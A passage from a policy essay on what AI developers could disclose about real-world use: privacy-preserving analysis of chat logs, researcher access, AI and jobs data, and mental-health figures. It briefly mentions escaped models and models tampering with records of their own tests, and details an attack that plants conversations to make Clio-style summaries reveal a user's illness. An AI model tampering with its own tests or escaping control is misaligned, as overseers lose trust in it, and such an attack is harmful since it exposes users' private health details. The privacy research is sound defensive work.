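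The escaped model is also a problem for the investors' test. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) argue in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* that the story of a runaway superintelligence doesn't belong in corporate filings. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might count as material anyway, because of the investigations that followed. A contained escape that cost nothing almost certainly wouldn't count, although it could be the best warning of the next break-in.

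### Support from the right

Demand for disclosure also comes from people who dislike regulation. The America First Policy Institute, founded by veterans of Donald Trump's first administration, wants Congress to make the largest developers publish the values and behaviour they train their models to follow. It would also require frontier developers to publish their test methods and results, safety plans that cover risks to children, and reports of serious incidents, including harm to children. Whistleblowers would get legal protection. The government wouldn't tell companies which values to choose. Customers could switch to another model, and courts could compare a company's precautions with those of its competitors.

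The institute's most persuasive example is the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. According to the lawsuit over his death, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and the company took no further action. The public found out only because lawyers obtained the information. A regular count of flagged conversations, and of what the company did about them, could reveal such failures earlier. The institute's proposal covers policies, test results and incident reports, but not running totals from everyday use.

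It also wants results from tests of political neutrality because it believes most models lean left, though few Democrats would put that first. But in Annenberg's summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Job loss was the top fear of both parties in Anthropic's national survey. The parties could plausibly agree to require disclosure but disagree about what developers should disclose.

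### When fear is a poor guide

People may worry about the wrong things. In Anthropic's national survey, 56% feared that AI would leave people unable to think for themselves. About a fifth of this group expected significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried, so the people who fear dependence seem to be less dependent themselves. They may be thinking of their children or students, which would be sensible, but a regulator trying to find dependence would do better to look beyond the people who complain about it.

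Familiarity also affects which concerns people name. Anthropic points out that the most common fears all have precedents in older technology, such as job losses from automation and dependency on smartphones. Hardly anyone would think to ask how often a model tampers with the records of its own test. Polls are a bad way to choose indicators for rare and enormous harms, so experts should be able to add such indicators whatever the polls show.

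A company can easily count minutes of late-night use, but it is very hard to tell whether a chatbot made a child's depression worse. A company under pressure to publish something will publish the minutes, and readers may start to treat late-night use as the harm itself. Stating the concern separately from the question the data can answer at least lets readers see the difference and shows researchers what they still need to study.

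Public opinion can also change before there is enough data to form a baseline. In two Annenberg surveys taken about four months apart in 2026, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. Every three or four years, officials could let the public choose the subjects for disclosure, then keep the definitions fixed until the next choice.

Data can be useful even when it shows that a fear is unjustified. If only 1% of teenagers used a chatbot late at night, parents could stop worrying about it and officials could drop the indicator. But only 15% of Americans told Anthropic that they trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, so a low number wouldn't reassure many parents unless someone outside the company had checked it.

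## How can data on real use be published without exposing users?

An outsider who wants to check a developer's figures needs some access to the conversations behind them, and people talk to chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Removing users' names isn't enough to protect them. In 2006 AOL released about 20 million web searches by some 650,000 customers, with a number in place of each name. Within days The New York Times used the searches under one number to find Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia.

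Developers can release deployment data in four main forms, which the table lists from least to most revealing.

| Form | Example | What an outsider can check | Who is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals | The number of conversations about medicine doses in March | Whether the figure rises or falls | Almost nobody, unless the count is tiny |
| Classified summaries | Groups of similar conversations, each with a description and a size | What people use the model for, including uses nobody expected | Anyone whose details slip into a description |
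| Access for vetted researchers | A university team studies the records under strict conditions | The team's own questions, and the company's labels if the team can read conversations | Users, if a researcher is careless or dishonest |
| Released conversations | A public file of chats | Nearly everything, including the company's labels and arithmetic | Anyone recognisable from what they wrote |

Released conversations usually come from volunteers. People contributed the million chats in WildChat, a public dataset, in return for free use of OpenAI's GPT models. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) notes that the dataset still included several sensitive chats, which are no longer in the public file. Volunteers also use AI differently from paying customers. For example, many WildChat users wanted prompts for an image generator. Consent can also work on a smaller scale. Anthropic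 may share participants' de-identified answers to its interview studies with researchers or journalists, depending on the choices each participant makes during the interview.

### How Clio groups conversations

Most of the recent work has focused on summaries sorted into categories. The best-documented system is Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, including Jack Clark, 2024) explains how it works.

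1. Extraction. Claude reads each conversation in a random sample and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. It has instructions to leave out private details. Ordinary software records simple features such as the number of messages.
2. Clustering. Another model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the answers into a chosen number of groups. It assigns each answer to the nearest of several central points, moves each point to the middle of its group, and repeats.
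3. Summary. Claude reads some of the answers in a group, along with a few from outside it for contrast, and writes a title and a short description.
4. Minimum size. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. It needs both limits because one person can have hundreds of conversations.
5. Privacy check. Claude rates each description from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes those that score below 3.

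Clio also arranges the groups under broader headings. For example, a WildChat user asked why their crew in a Roblox game would want to play ranked matches when the top crews were online. Clio put the conversation in a group called "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings", under a broader heading about media and entertainment. Readers of the results would learn that people ask for this kind of advice, but nothing about the crew.

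Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a large developer can't plausibly object to the computing cost. Having staff review the results costs more.

### How accurate the groups are

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, whose topics they knew. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20. In a second set, about subjects such as making illegal drugs, it categorized 84% correctly. The researchers attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which also made the test conversations worse.

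Those tests covered only what conversations were about. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the company didn't validate Clio in the original paper for judging how a model behaved or how a user felt. Public worries about mental health and misalignment depend on those judgements, so the 94% is not evidence that figures on either topic are accurate.

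Anthropic also warns that Claude tends to interpret conversations too negatively. When asked what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find a problem in every one unless the question allows "nothing" as an answer. It may describe ordinary agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Running Clio twice on the same data also produces different groups. For these reasons, Anthropic advises against using the groups to measure how common a harm is and recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories instead.

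According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI removed personal details from the data for its 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT*, then applied five classifiers with up to 333 fixed labels each. It published only results that combined data from at least 100 users. Fixed labels are better for tracking a known problem from month to month, but they can't reveal a use that nobody thought to list. A developer could group the data without preset labels to discover a new problem, then add a label to count it.

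### Attempts to recover private details

Anthropic tested Clio's privacy on 5,000 real conversations. A Claude model rated about 10% of them as containing private information. That share fell to about 1.5% after the extraction step and to zero in the final group descriptions. The model had rated 98% of a separate set of test examples correctly, but Anthropic was still using its own model to check its own system.

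Summaries that quote users are much riskier. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable strings in 3,000 artificial conversations. When the summaries quoted examples, they exposed planted strings from 50 of the 52 groups of conversations that contained any. Mehta then required at least 25 conversations per group and removed anything that looked like an identifier, which eliminated the measured leaks but cut the number of published groups from 54 to 32. The filter was designed to match the planted strings, so it would probably do worse on real secrets. Clio writes descriptions instead of quoting users, which avoids the most obvious leaks.

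Annamalai and colleagues tested an attack on their own copy of Clio, which they ran on 1,000 WildChat conversations plus artificial medical chats. They tried to discover the illness of a person whose age, sex and one symptom they already knew. To do this, they planted conversations designed to be grouped with that person's and to make the group's published description reveal the illness.

With Alibaba's Qwen models, the attack recovered the illness in up to 65% of cases. With Claude models, which Anthropic uses, the attacker got a confident answer in 17% of cases, and all of those answers were right. The attack succeeded less often with larger samples. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the success rate fell from 26% with 1,000 conversations to 2% with 100,000. In a separate test, Clio's privacy check flagged none of the 163 descriptions that revealed an illness.

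Anthropic hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London to examine the summaries it released in August 2026. In two weeks, the specialists couldn't identify any user, though they linked one group to a popular open-source project. They worked from the published data, so their result doesn't rule out the attack, which depended on planting conversations beforehand. Anthropic considers planting possible but "far out of proportion to the reward", partly because it doesn't announce the sampling period until a study is over. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people who know them, could learn of a study's design in advance.

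Anthropic seems right that the attack is impractical for now. The experiment put the target's conversation in the sample, whereas a real study might draw 250,000 conversations from 100 million. That conversation would then have a 1 in 400 chance of being included, and the attacker would need to plant about 400 times as many conversations. But Clio's protection depends on attacks being difficult, and they tend to get easier over time.

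### Differential privacy

Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee instead. The publisher adds random noise to a result, in an amount calibrated so that one person's data barely changes what anyone sees. Suppose two datasets, D and D′, are identical except that one includes your record. A publishing method M satisfies differential privacy if, for every set of possible results E,

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

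The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure, which can be zero. If ε is 1 and δ is zero, no result is more than about 2.7 times as likely with your record as without it. If ε is 10, the limit is about 22,000 times, which is very weak protection. The guarantee holds however much an attacker already knows about you.

Suppose a developer wants to publish how many conversations last month included a dangerous mistake about medicine. It sets ε to 1 and counts at most one conversation per user, so removing one person changes the total by no more than 1. It then adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and rarely produces large values. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 × k/ε, where k is the most conversations one user can add to the count. Here k and ε are both 1, so the standard deviation is about 1.4.

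If the developer counts up to 20 conversations per user, one person can change the total by 20, and the noise has to hide a change of that size. Its standard deviation rises to about 28. The noise is the same size whatever the true count, so it does far more damage to small numbers:

| True count | Noise with one conversation per user | Noise with up to 20 per user |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.3% of the count | 6% |
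| 30 | 5% | 94% |

If the published figure were 30, the true number of dangerous mistakes could then easily be close to zero or nearly 60. Data on rare harms is therefore the hardest to publish, even though some of those harms are the ones people most want to know about.

The developer could count people instead of conversations, which brings the noise back to 1.4. But someone who got bad advice once would then count the same as someone who got it 20 times. Any cap similarly leaves out part of what the heaviest users do, and they may be the people most at risk.

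Regular publication makes the problem worse, because the ε values of separate releases add up. Twelve monthly figures with an ε of 1 each could give a regular user a total ε of 12 over the year. To keep the annual total at 1, each month's figure could use only one-twelfth of that, and the noise on a monthly count of people would have a standard deviation of about 17, which makes it harder to establish a monthly baseline. One remedy is to publish common events monthly and rare ones yearly. An event with 30 cases a month has 360 a year, and if each user can still add no more than 20 cases, the noise on the yearly count has a standard deviation of about 28, or 8% of the total. However, a yearly figure may arrive too late to serve as a warning.

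Written descriptions are harder to protect than counts. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Clio with differential privacy, built at Google. The system chooses keywords for each group of conversations from noisy counts, and a model writes the description from those keywords alone. At the loosest privacy setting, it captured 72% of the topics that an unprotected version found, but at the strictest it captured only 8%. Even the strictest setting had a total ε of about 5, a much weaker guarantee than in the example above. The system also protected single conversations rather than everything a person had said. To protect everything a person has said, a system must limit each user's contribution and track the privacy lost at every stage, according to *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026).

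Annamalai and colleagues also attacked a version of Urania. With ε at 25, between 15% and 51% of the attacker's confident answers were right, compared with 100% against Clio. With ε at 50 and Qwen models, the figure was again 100%. A company can therefore truthfully say it uses differential privacy while giving users little privacy. A disclosure rule would need to require the company to publish its ε and say whether the guarantee covers a conversation or a person. Peter Kairouz of Google helped write both papers, so he has some interest in showing that formal guarantees work better than Anthropic's approach.

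Google has since improved on Urania with *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026). In this method, a model proposes topics directly from noisy keyword counts, which worked better in the paper's tests at strict privacy settings. The protection can apply to each conversation or to each person. If the noise hides every keyword, the model proposes topics from its general knowledge, so the headings may be guesses about what people ask. Rare subjects still tend to disappear.

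A developer could publish noisy counts of rare harms and give exact counts to a regulator or auditor bound by secrecy. Anthropic already relaxes Clio's privacy protections when it looks for abuse. It omits the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to particular accounts. Even the exact counts would be incomplete. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio would miss a single example of extreme misuse.

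### What outsiders have been allowed to study

In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups, METR and laboratories at Stanford and Oxford, use Clio to study their own questions. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). The Stanford team found that over half involved giving Claude work with serious consequences. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies by outsiders of an AI company's own usage data, and it has released the grouped results for anyone to use.

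The researchers were fairly independent. Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, information that would help people misuse Claude, company secrets and accuracy, and they were free to publish embarrassing findings. But Anthropic chose groups it already knew, paid for the Clio runs and had the final say on which data to share. It removed or redacted between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study. Those it removed or redacted for safety reasons described how users got around its safeguards. It also withheld all the answers to one Oxford question because it suspected bad wording had produced misleading groups.

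The outside researchers in Anthropic's pilot saw only categories and percentages, not Claude conversations, so they could choose the questions but couldn't check whether Claude had answered them correctly. They practised on WildChat, where they could read the chats, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories with Claude's users. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run, and hasn't decided how far to expand it.

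David Deming, a Harvard economist, wrote OpenAI's 2025 study with a team made up largely of OpenAI staff. Automated classifiers labelled the messages so that the team didn't have to read them. This kind of collaboration brings in outside expertise, but it doesn't let a sceptical outside team study its own questions.

European law offers a model for compulsory access. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, lets researchers apply to a national regulator for data from the largest platforms and search engines. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data and agree to publish their results free of charge. Their research must concern either "systemic risks" in the EU or how well companies reduce them. These risks include harm to children and to people's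 mental wellbeing.

If the regulator approves, it tells the company to provide the data. The company then has 15 days to ask for a change, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. Any such request must suggest an alternative. This route opened in October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. Fines under the Act can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public posts, which a separate part of Article 40 covers.

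Article 40 applies only to services that the Commission has designated, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025. But if the Commission treats a chatbot as a search engine, the company could argue that its duty to share data covers only searches, not other conversations. A similar rule written for AI developers would settle that question and stop companies from choosing who studies them. Researchers would probably have to work in a secure room that data can't leave, because private conversations are more sensitive than public posts.

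### What usage data leaves out

Business customers are the biggest gap in Anthropic's published work on Clio. The 2024 results and the 2026 pilot excluded Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans and companies that use Claude through its API. The Economic Index does report on API use, so the gap is partly a choice. Businesses have trade secrets and contracts to protect, but leaving them out could hide many of the automated tasks that matter most for jobs. It also hides people who talk to a model through another company's app and may not know whose model it is.

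Some customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the developer doesn't keep their conversations. Anthropic excludes these customers from Clio, and no investigator can later search their conversations for a problem. A developer could in principle classify each message as it passed through and keep only a running count, but customers who paid for confidentiality might object to that too.

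Nobody can collect central records of how people use open-weight models such as Qwen, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Companies that rent out computers to run these models could report some figures, and researchers could survey people about what they use, but a criminal running a model at home would appear in neither. If a developer's count of dangerous requests fell by half after it improved its safeguards, some of the people making those requests might have moved to an open-weight model.

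Even complete records would contain only what people typed and what the model replied, so a log can show that a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose but not whether anyone took it.

The last problem is that the developer's own model usually classifies the conversations. If Claude doesn't recognise a certain kind of flattery as harmful when it talks to users, it may also miss that flattery when it labels their conversations. Anthropic also plans to keep updating the models inside Clio, which could make a harm appear to rise or fall when only the classifier has changed.

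Small classifier errors matter a great deal when the harm is rare. If 1,000 conversations in a million are harmful, a classifier that catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 900 harmful conversations and 9,990 harmless ones. More than nine in ten of its flags will be false. If the next version wrongly flags 1.1%, the total will rise by another 999, even though the number of harmful conversations hasn't changed.

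An independent auditor could correct much of this by reading a random 500 of the flagged conversations. About 8% would turn out to be harmful, which would put the number of real cases caught at around 900, give or take about 130. But the auditor would be reading conversations that are probably among the most private the company holds.

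## What could developers publish about AI and jobs?

Developers probably already publish more data from real use about work than about any other subject. Anthropic and OpenAI regularly release figures on the tasks people use their models for, and Microsoft researchers have published a similar study of the company's Copilot chatbot. No law required them to publish this. The figures show what people use AI for at work, but they can't show whether anyone loses a job as a result, because that also depends on employers and their customers.

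### What three companies have released

All three companies match conversations to O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and the activities each involves. A model reads a conversation and picks the closest activity, and researchers look up which occupations normally involve it. A request to reconcile a bank statement, for example, would count as bookkeeping.

Anthropic (2026) sampled use from 5 to 12 February for its March Economic Index report. The sample contained one million conversations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. In June, Anthropic switched from one-week samples to continuous sampling. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises the September 2025 study by Deming and OpenAI staff, and OpenAI now updates its figures regularly in *Signals individual data* (2026). The Microsoft study is *Working with AI*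 (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025).

| Product and release | Sample | Matched to | A main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, June 2026 | Continuous sample, spring 2026 | Occupations, through their usual tasks | Personal use was about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and almost 50% at weekends |
| ChatGPT, September 2025 | 1.5 million consumer conversations | Topics and work activities | About 30% of use was for work |
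| ChatGPT, July 2026 | Over 800,000 work messages from US users in eight job groups | Detailed activities and the user's stated occupation | 16.8% of messages concerned another occupation's tasks |
| ChatGPT, October 2026 | Work messages from individual accounts, early 2025 to September 2026 | 165 broader activities in nearly 100 countries | The ten most common activities fell from 56% to 51.1% of classified messages |
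| Copilot, July 2025 | 200,000 US conversations, January to September 2024 | Broader activities, once for the user and once for the AI | In 40% of conversations the two had nothing in common |

Microsoft's double matching, which labels both what the user is trying to do and what the chatbot does, is a good idea because a single label would hide the difference between helping with a job and doing one. When someone asks how to print a document, they are trying to operate office equipment, while the chatbot is doing a trainer's work. But the sample is old, from before most people could give AI a long task to do unsupervised.

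Anthropic counts a session as automated if the user hands over the task with little further input. When people used chat or Cowork to produce a blog post or article, the median conversation went through 13 rounds. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the median session that produced one contained a single human prompt. A list of tasks would not show this difference. The sample leans heavily towards technical work, since computing and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of Claude use but only 4% of American jobs.

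OpenAI's regular series on individual accounts leaves out its agent tool, Codex, and enterprise accounts, for which it publishes separate figures. These omissions are a growing problem for anyone who wants a baseline. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of active Codex users rose more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and that Codex had largely replaced ChatGPT for business use inside OpenAI. If other companies make the same switch, the series could show work use levelling off just as people began delegating much more of their work to agents.

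In *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026), OpenAI invites researchers to match the October release to other economic indicators, and anyone can reuse the files if they credit Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), *OpenAI Signals v3.0*. This release has a different weakness, because it gives shares of messages, which can fall even when the number of messages rises. According to Clubic's *Ce que les Français demandent vraiment à ChatGPT au travail* (2026), correcting and revising documents fell from 24.4% of classified French work messages in early 2025 to 17.1% in the third quarter of 2026. If the number of those work messages had doubled in that time, requests to correct and revise documents would have risen by about 40%.

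Companies also update voluntary data series on their own schedule. In mid-November 2026, the public dashboard for Anthropic's index still showed 26 June as its last update.

### Whose job is it?

Someone who asks an AI for help with a task may not work in the occupation that the task is matched to. In *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) measured how often this happens by comparing OpenAI users' messages with the jobs they had given when signing up for ChatGPT Business. They set aside the 61.5% of work messages that could have come from almost any office job, such as requests to draft an email. Of the rest, 43.5% concerned tasks that normally belong to an occupation other than the user's. The share was 75% for designers and 77% for customer service staff.

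Suppose a salesperson asks ChatGPT to analyse a customer dataset that would once have gone to an analyst. The analyst has lost work, but a method that looks only at the task would record this as AI use in the analyst's occupation, and a reader might conclude that analysts are getting faster. Anthropic's data shows signs of the same problem. Managers made up 23% of respondents to its user survey, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions.

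Chin and Richmond warn that their results don't estimate which occupations will gain or lose jobs. A salesperson may use AI for an analysis once, then go back to the analyst. OpenAI's September follow-up, *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), reports that some tasks borrowed from other occupations do become a regular part of how people use AI. These workers' job titles needn't change, so official employment statistics could miss the change in their work for years.

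### The same usage, more jobs or fewer

Even with perfect matching, usage alone wouldn't be enough to forecast employment. Suppose people in an occupation spend 12 hours of a 40-hour week on tasks that AI lets them finish in half the time. They can now produce the same output in 34 hours, which is 15% less labour. If customers bought exactly as much as before, employers would need 15% fewer people.

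Customers usually buy more when something gets cheaper, though. Suppose prices also fall by 15%. How strongly customers respond is the price elasticity of demand, written η (eta). If η is constant, output changes by a factor of 0.85^(−η). Each unit takes 0.85 times as much labour as before, so

employment after ÷ employment before = 0.85 × 0.85^(−η) = 0.85^(1−η)

| Elasticity (η) | Change in output | Change in employment |
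|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +8% | −8% |
| 1 | +18% | None |
| 2 | +38% | +18% |

People use AI for the same 30% of their original work in every row, so the developer's figures alone wouldn't show which occupation is shrinking and which is growing. If conversations rose in line with output, the developer would see more of them in all three rows, including the one where employment fell by 8%.

The example assumes that customers get the whole saving, which is favourable to workers. If wages are only 60% of an employer's costs, a 15% saving on labour cuts the price by 9%. Employment then rises by about 3% if the elasticity is 2, but falls if it is below about 1.7. If the employer keeps the saving as profit, prices don't change and employment falls by 15%.

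Bank tellers are the usual historical example. After American banks installed cash machines, the average urban branch went from about 20 tellers in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Branches had become cheaper to run, so banks opened more, and the total number of tellers didn't fall in those years. The total fell later, once customers could bank on their phones, so an occupation that keeps its jobs after one technology arrives can still lose them when another does.

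OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) gives several reasons why an occupation might grow even though AI can do many of its tasks, including lower prices, customers who want to deal with a person, and institutions that need someone to hold accountable. The arithmetic is sound, though the argument is convenient for a company that sells AI.

### What payroll records and surveys add

Payroll records can show who has a job. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of American workers. The first version of their study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Their August 2026 update found employment in this group 19% below that of its peers, but no widespread displacement across the workforce.

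A gap of 19% can arise without employers dismissing 19% of these young people, because many may never have been hired and some of the gap may come from growth elsewhere. The gap could also have causes other than AI. Technology companies, which employ a lot of young programmers, hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose. The Stanford team tried to allow for this by comparing workers within the same firm and by leaving out technology companies, and the pattern remained.

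Other researchers found nothing comparable. Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution used the official monthly household survey for *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025). They found that almost three years after ChatGPT's release, the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when earlier technologies arrived, and unemployment had not clearly risen in the occupations most exposed to AI. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations about their chatbot use and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) ruled out average effects on pay or hours of more than about 2%.

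These results can both be true. The Stanford gap is among the youngest workers in a few occupations, who are too few to change national totals much. The Danish data also end in 2024, before coding agents spread. Neither result is conclusive evidence of how the AI that employers are buying now affects jobs.

In a survey it began in April 2026, Anthropic linked about 9,700 responses to samples of each respondent's Claude sessions. Only 10% of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job in the next year, but over a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing theirs. People who delegated the most to Claude were more optimistic about their pay and job security. This finding may be too reassuring, because the survey reached regular Claude users, and people who have already lost their jobs to AI are less likely to use Claude regularly.

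The most direct evidence from a developer concerns its own staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior positions have become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. By August, its interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Output per person rose, and even non-technical employees would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic is not a typical employer. A smaller share of junior hires can also still mean more junior hires if the company is growing quickly, so it would be more useful to publish the number of junior hires alongside the share.

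### What linking the data would answer

It would be useful to know whether an employer that starts using AI then hires fewer people than it otherwise would have. Usage data can show when its staff began giving tasks to AI, and payroll data can show how its hiring changed.

Suppose accounting firms that adopted AI in January hire 20% fewer graduates over the next year, while similar firms that waited hire 15% fewer. Most of the fall then has some other cause, and adoption might explain the remaining five percentage points. If the firms that waited hadn't cut hiring at all, AI would look much more important. Data on the adopters alone would show the same 20% fall in both cases.

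The comparison could still mislead. A firm in trouble may buy AI because it already plans to cut staff. A firm that does well out of AI may also take customers from one that doesn't use it, and the job losses would then occur at the firm without AI. Researchers would need several years of data and some information about sales to separate these effects.

The Stanford team has already roughly linked the two kinds of data. They used Anthropic's published index to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks to Claude from those where people mostly work alongside it, and found that employment of young workers fell mainly in the first group. This distinction is more informative than a general measure of exposure to AI, but the team had to assume that every employer in an occupation uses AI in the same way.

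OpenAI has also begun to compare its usage data with demand for labour. A November 2026 instalment of its *Work at the Frontier* series, produced with the freelance marketplace Upwork, reported that demand was shifting between services and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. This benefits freelancers who get those projects, but it doesn't show what happened to people who lost their old work.

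It would be better to link AI usage to payrolls employer by employer. Developers shouldn't publish each employer's usage, since that would expose their customers, but they could send the data to a national statistics office. The office could match each business account to the employer's payroll record and publish only combined results. This would miss people who use a personal account at work, so the office would also need a survey.

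### Duties on employers

The best-known proposals to require disclosure about jobs apply to employers rather than AI developers. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would make large companies and federal agencies tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off because of AI, how many they had hired or retrained because of it, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled. The department would publish summaries.

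New York has already tried a simpler approach using layoff notices, which employers with at least 50 full-time staff in the state generally have to file 90 days before a large layoff. Since March 2025 the form has included a checkbox for "technological innovation or automation" as a reason, and an employer that ticks it has to say what the technology was. By early 2026 about 160 companies, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had filed notices, and none had ticked the box.

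AI may have played no part in any of those layoffs, but employers also have reasons to leave the box empty even if it did. Admitting that software replaced people is embarrassing, most layoffs have several causes, and nobody checks. With investors, a chief executive may instead prefer to credit AI for job cuts that followed from weak sales. Any question about an employer's reasons will have this problem.

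The form would also miss an employer that stops recruiting graduates, since it has no layoff to report. If AI mostly affects young people by reducing hiring, as the Stanford results suggest it might, layoff notices would miss most of the effect. The Hawley–Warner bill does better because it also covers unfilled vacancies, but an employer would still have to decide which of them it would have filled without AI. Counts of junior staff hired, dismissed and not replaced would be easier to check, and researchers could work out the causes.

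### Duties on developers

A developer can report how other companies use its models, but not whether those companies lay people off. In its June 2026 *Economic Policy Framework*, Anthropic supports requiring "AI labs and firms", including itself, to report on deployment patterns and effects on the workforce. It favours directly observable measures, such as how many people use AI, how intensively they use it, and how productive workers are at different levels of adoption. It also wants regular government surveys about AI, a small government unit to track AI's effects in each sector, and more money for statistical agencies.

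This proposal goes further than the company's other June proposal, on catastrophic risk, which has no such duty, but the passage on measurement here is short and sets no schedule, size threshold or penalty. Anthropic concedes that "data from a single company cannot tell the whole story", which is a good reason for a legal duty. If only one developer publishes, its figures will rise and fall as customers switch to or from its rivals.

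The framework's larger proposals depend on this data more than Anthropic admits. The framework would expand unemployment insurance and other support as national unemployment rises from around 5% to around 10%, and at the higher level it would also support rules to slow how quickly individual firms displace workers. Unemployment is a sensible trigger for benefits, because people without jobs need support whether or not AI is the cause. But officials couldn't enforce a rule on the pace of displacement without knowing which firms were replacing people and what part AI played.

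Anthropic also lists signals that could worsen while unemployment stays low, including wages, underemployment and the share of national income that goes to workers. Developers hold none of these figures. Governments already collect most of them but lack a good enough measure of AI use to compare them with.

### A minimum set of figures

Economists have asked for such a measure. Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues wanted usage data from all the leading AI companies, covering individuals and businesses, because they had to rely heavily on Anthropic's. In 2017 Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in *Nature* that governments should combine their own statistics with private companies' data. Anthropic's framework cites a 2025 paper by the American Economic Association's Committee on Economic Statistics, *Measuring the Economic Effects of Artificial Intelligence*, in support of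 reporting by AI companies.

These requests leave a lot of the detail open. For the studies described above, a workable minimum would be five figures, each broken down by month and country:

- The number of active users and sessions, with separate totals for personal accounts, business accounts, agent tools and API customers. This turns shares into quantities and shows when people move from one product to another.
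- The share of work use that falls under each O*NET activity, at a level of detail that all developers share.
- The share of sessions in each activity in which the user hands over the whole task.
- The estimated time a skilled person would have needed for the tasks people hand over. Johnston and colleagues already estimate this for Codex, and found that the share of individual users who had given it at least one task of more than eight hours rose almost tenfold in the first half of 2026.
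- Business use by the customer's industry and size, with the identities of the customers going only to the statistics office.

Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some of the data on this list, but they use different categories and omit different items. The time estimates are the least reliable item, because a model usually makes them and because a task that would have taken a person eight hours may be one that nobody would have paid for. The breakdown by industry would probably be the most useful for connecting AI use with employment, since payroll statistics already use the same industries.

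## What could developers publish about mental health and child safety?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many people show signs of serious mental distress while using ChatGPT. It gives a weekly share of users and a share of messages for each of three problems. Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. The table uses that figure to convert the shares of users into numbers of people.

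| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person can appear in more than one row, so the total is between 1.2 million and just under 3 million. OpenAI doesn't seem to have updated these percentages. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (August 2026) still used the percentage for suicidal planning. At ChatGPT's current claimed total of 900 million users, that comes to 1.35 million people a week.

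OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each problem, asked outside clinicians to review them, and used an automated system to flag conversations that matched. OpenAI called the results an initial analysis that might "change materially". It didn't say how many conversations it had checked or over what dates, and gave no breakdown by age or country and no figures for earlier months.

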